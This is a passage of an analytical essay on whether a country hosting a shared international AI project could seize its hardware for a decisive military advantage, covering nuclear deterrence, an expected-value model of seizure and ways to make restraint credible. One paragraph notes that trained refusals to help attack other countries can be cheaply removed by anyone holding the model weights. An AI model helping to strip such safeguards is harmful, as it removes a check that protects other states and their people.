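Forecasts based on past progress can fail badly. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of the best predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, scientists would have reached the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold in the 2070s, but AlphaFold arrived within a few years. Weapons, unlike protein predictions, also have to be manufactured, so the example is better evidence about research than about weapons.

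The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 is a partial precedent. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, but it had just 50 or so by mid-1948, and it never used them to stop the Soviet programme. Soviet spies helped that programme catch up in 1949. A host would likewise have to turn its lead into usable power before others stole or matched it. AI might help it do so faster, but stolen model weights are much easier to copy than a plutonium plant.

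### Would nuclear weapons survive?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are unsure whether AI could give any country a decisive strategic advantage. To gain one, a country would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could accept. Against a nuclear power, that means finding or disabling almost every weapon, because even a few surviving warheads could destroy several cities.

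Rendall and colleagues review the disagreement. Some analysts fear that AI could track submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences nearly perfect. Fearon, who returned to the subject in 2025, thinks countermeasures could defeat these methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others expect espionage to make any advantage brief. Nobody can settle the question by experiment, and governments keep the best evidence about their own submarines secret.

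If nuclear forces do survive, a host can't dominate Russia or China, so its advantage is not fully decisive. That does little to help most partners in a shared project. Of MacAskill's nine founders, only the United States and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons, and Britain draws its missiles from a stock it shares with the Americans. No British government would plausibly threaten nuclear war to recover a data centre. The host could also defeat many of the lesser penalties without being able to disarm anyone. Its AI system could weaken an embargo by designing replacement medicines, or an asset freeze by breaking into a foreign bank.

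### What the host believes

The host acts on its own estimate of what the hardware is worth, which may be wrong. It may seize the hardware even if it thinks a permanent advantage is unlikely. Suppose it sees a 90 per cent chance that the hardware is worth only 100 and a 10 per cent chance that it brings a permanent advantage worth 2,000 and frees the host from all penalties. Its expected gain is 90 + 200 = 290. If it is certain to lose 140 in the first case, from the end of cooperation and the partners' punishment combined, its expected loss is 0.9 × 140 = 126. The host therefore seizes the hardware, despite a 90 per cent chance of ending up 40 worse off.

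If the partners also think that a seizure could be decisive, they have strong reason to destroy the hardware at once, which raises r. The most dangerous combination is a host that believes a seizure could be decisive and partners who don't, because the host is tempted and expects a slow response. The partners therefore have a reason to state publicly how seriously they would take a seizure, even if some privately doubt that it would be decisive.

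Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a disabling attack might make governments quick to use force in a crisis. They also see reasons to doubt that fear of a rival's AI would lead to war, including that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

Fearon observes that European leaders in 1914 seem to have held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but they had lived for years with the same weapons without concluding that somebody must attack. He thinks such advantages usually make other causes of war worse rather than start wars by themselves. Similarly, the prospect of gaining a permanent advantage by seizing the hardware may have little effect while the partnership is going well, but become dangerous once its members are quarrelling about something else.

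### Promising not to use the lead

Partners would have less reason to act early if they trusted the host not to misuse a lead. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if its AI made it easy to do so. They see two main obstacles. A penalty that would restrain the United States today may be trivial once AI has multiplied its wealth and power. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or current ones find absolute power more attractive when it is within reach.

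A government normally has some reason to keep a public promise, because breaking it would damage its reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if the voters themselves benefited. And other governments can punish a country only if it still needs something from them.

Spending money to prove good intentions also does little to reassure a government's rivals. A restrained government would pay to avoid an attack while it was building its AI, but an aggressive one would pay even more readily because it would gain more from being left alone until it won. A useful commitment has to impose a loss only on a government that breaks its promise.

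Patell and Guest propose such a penalty, which resembles the hostages discussed earlier. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that it would lose them if it attacked anyone. Patell and Guest accept that an overwhelmingly powerful country might take the chips back. But the holder could destroy them as soon as an attack began, so the attacker would have to strike its victim and the holder at the same moment. They also suggest using as hostages things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. It is hard to imagine a government giving up world dominance to keep even the original copy of its constitution.

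Other measures would make misuse harder. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, but the law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI weapons might meet neither condition. Engineers could also build weapons that work only in defence. A missile that shuts itself down over a particular country is simpler to design and check than one that must determine who started a war, but rivals would still worry about the rest of the arsenal.

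Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help attack other countries. This would be the most useful form of restraint for shared hardware, because the host could gain less by seizing it. But anyone with the model weights can remove such refusals cheaply, and a host that had seized the site might have the weights. Even a system that still refused to design weapons could help with research that made them possible.

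Patell and Guest think that a believable promise is very hard to make if rivals are certain that the United States will win and will want to crush them. It becomes easier if rivals doubt either, or expect to catch up later, because the promise then has to reassure them for only a few years. Partners in a shared project would probably have such doubts before a seizure. Afterwards, they would have little reason to believe a new promise from a government that had just broken its most important one to them.
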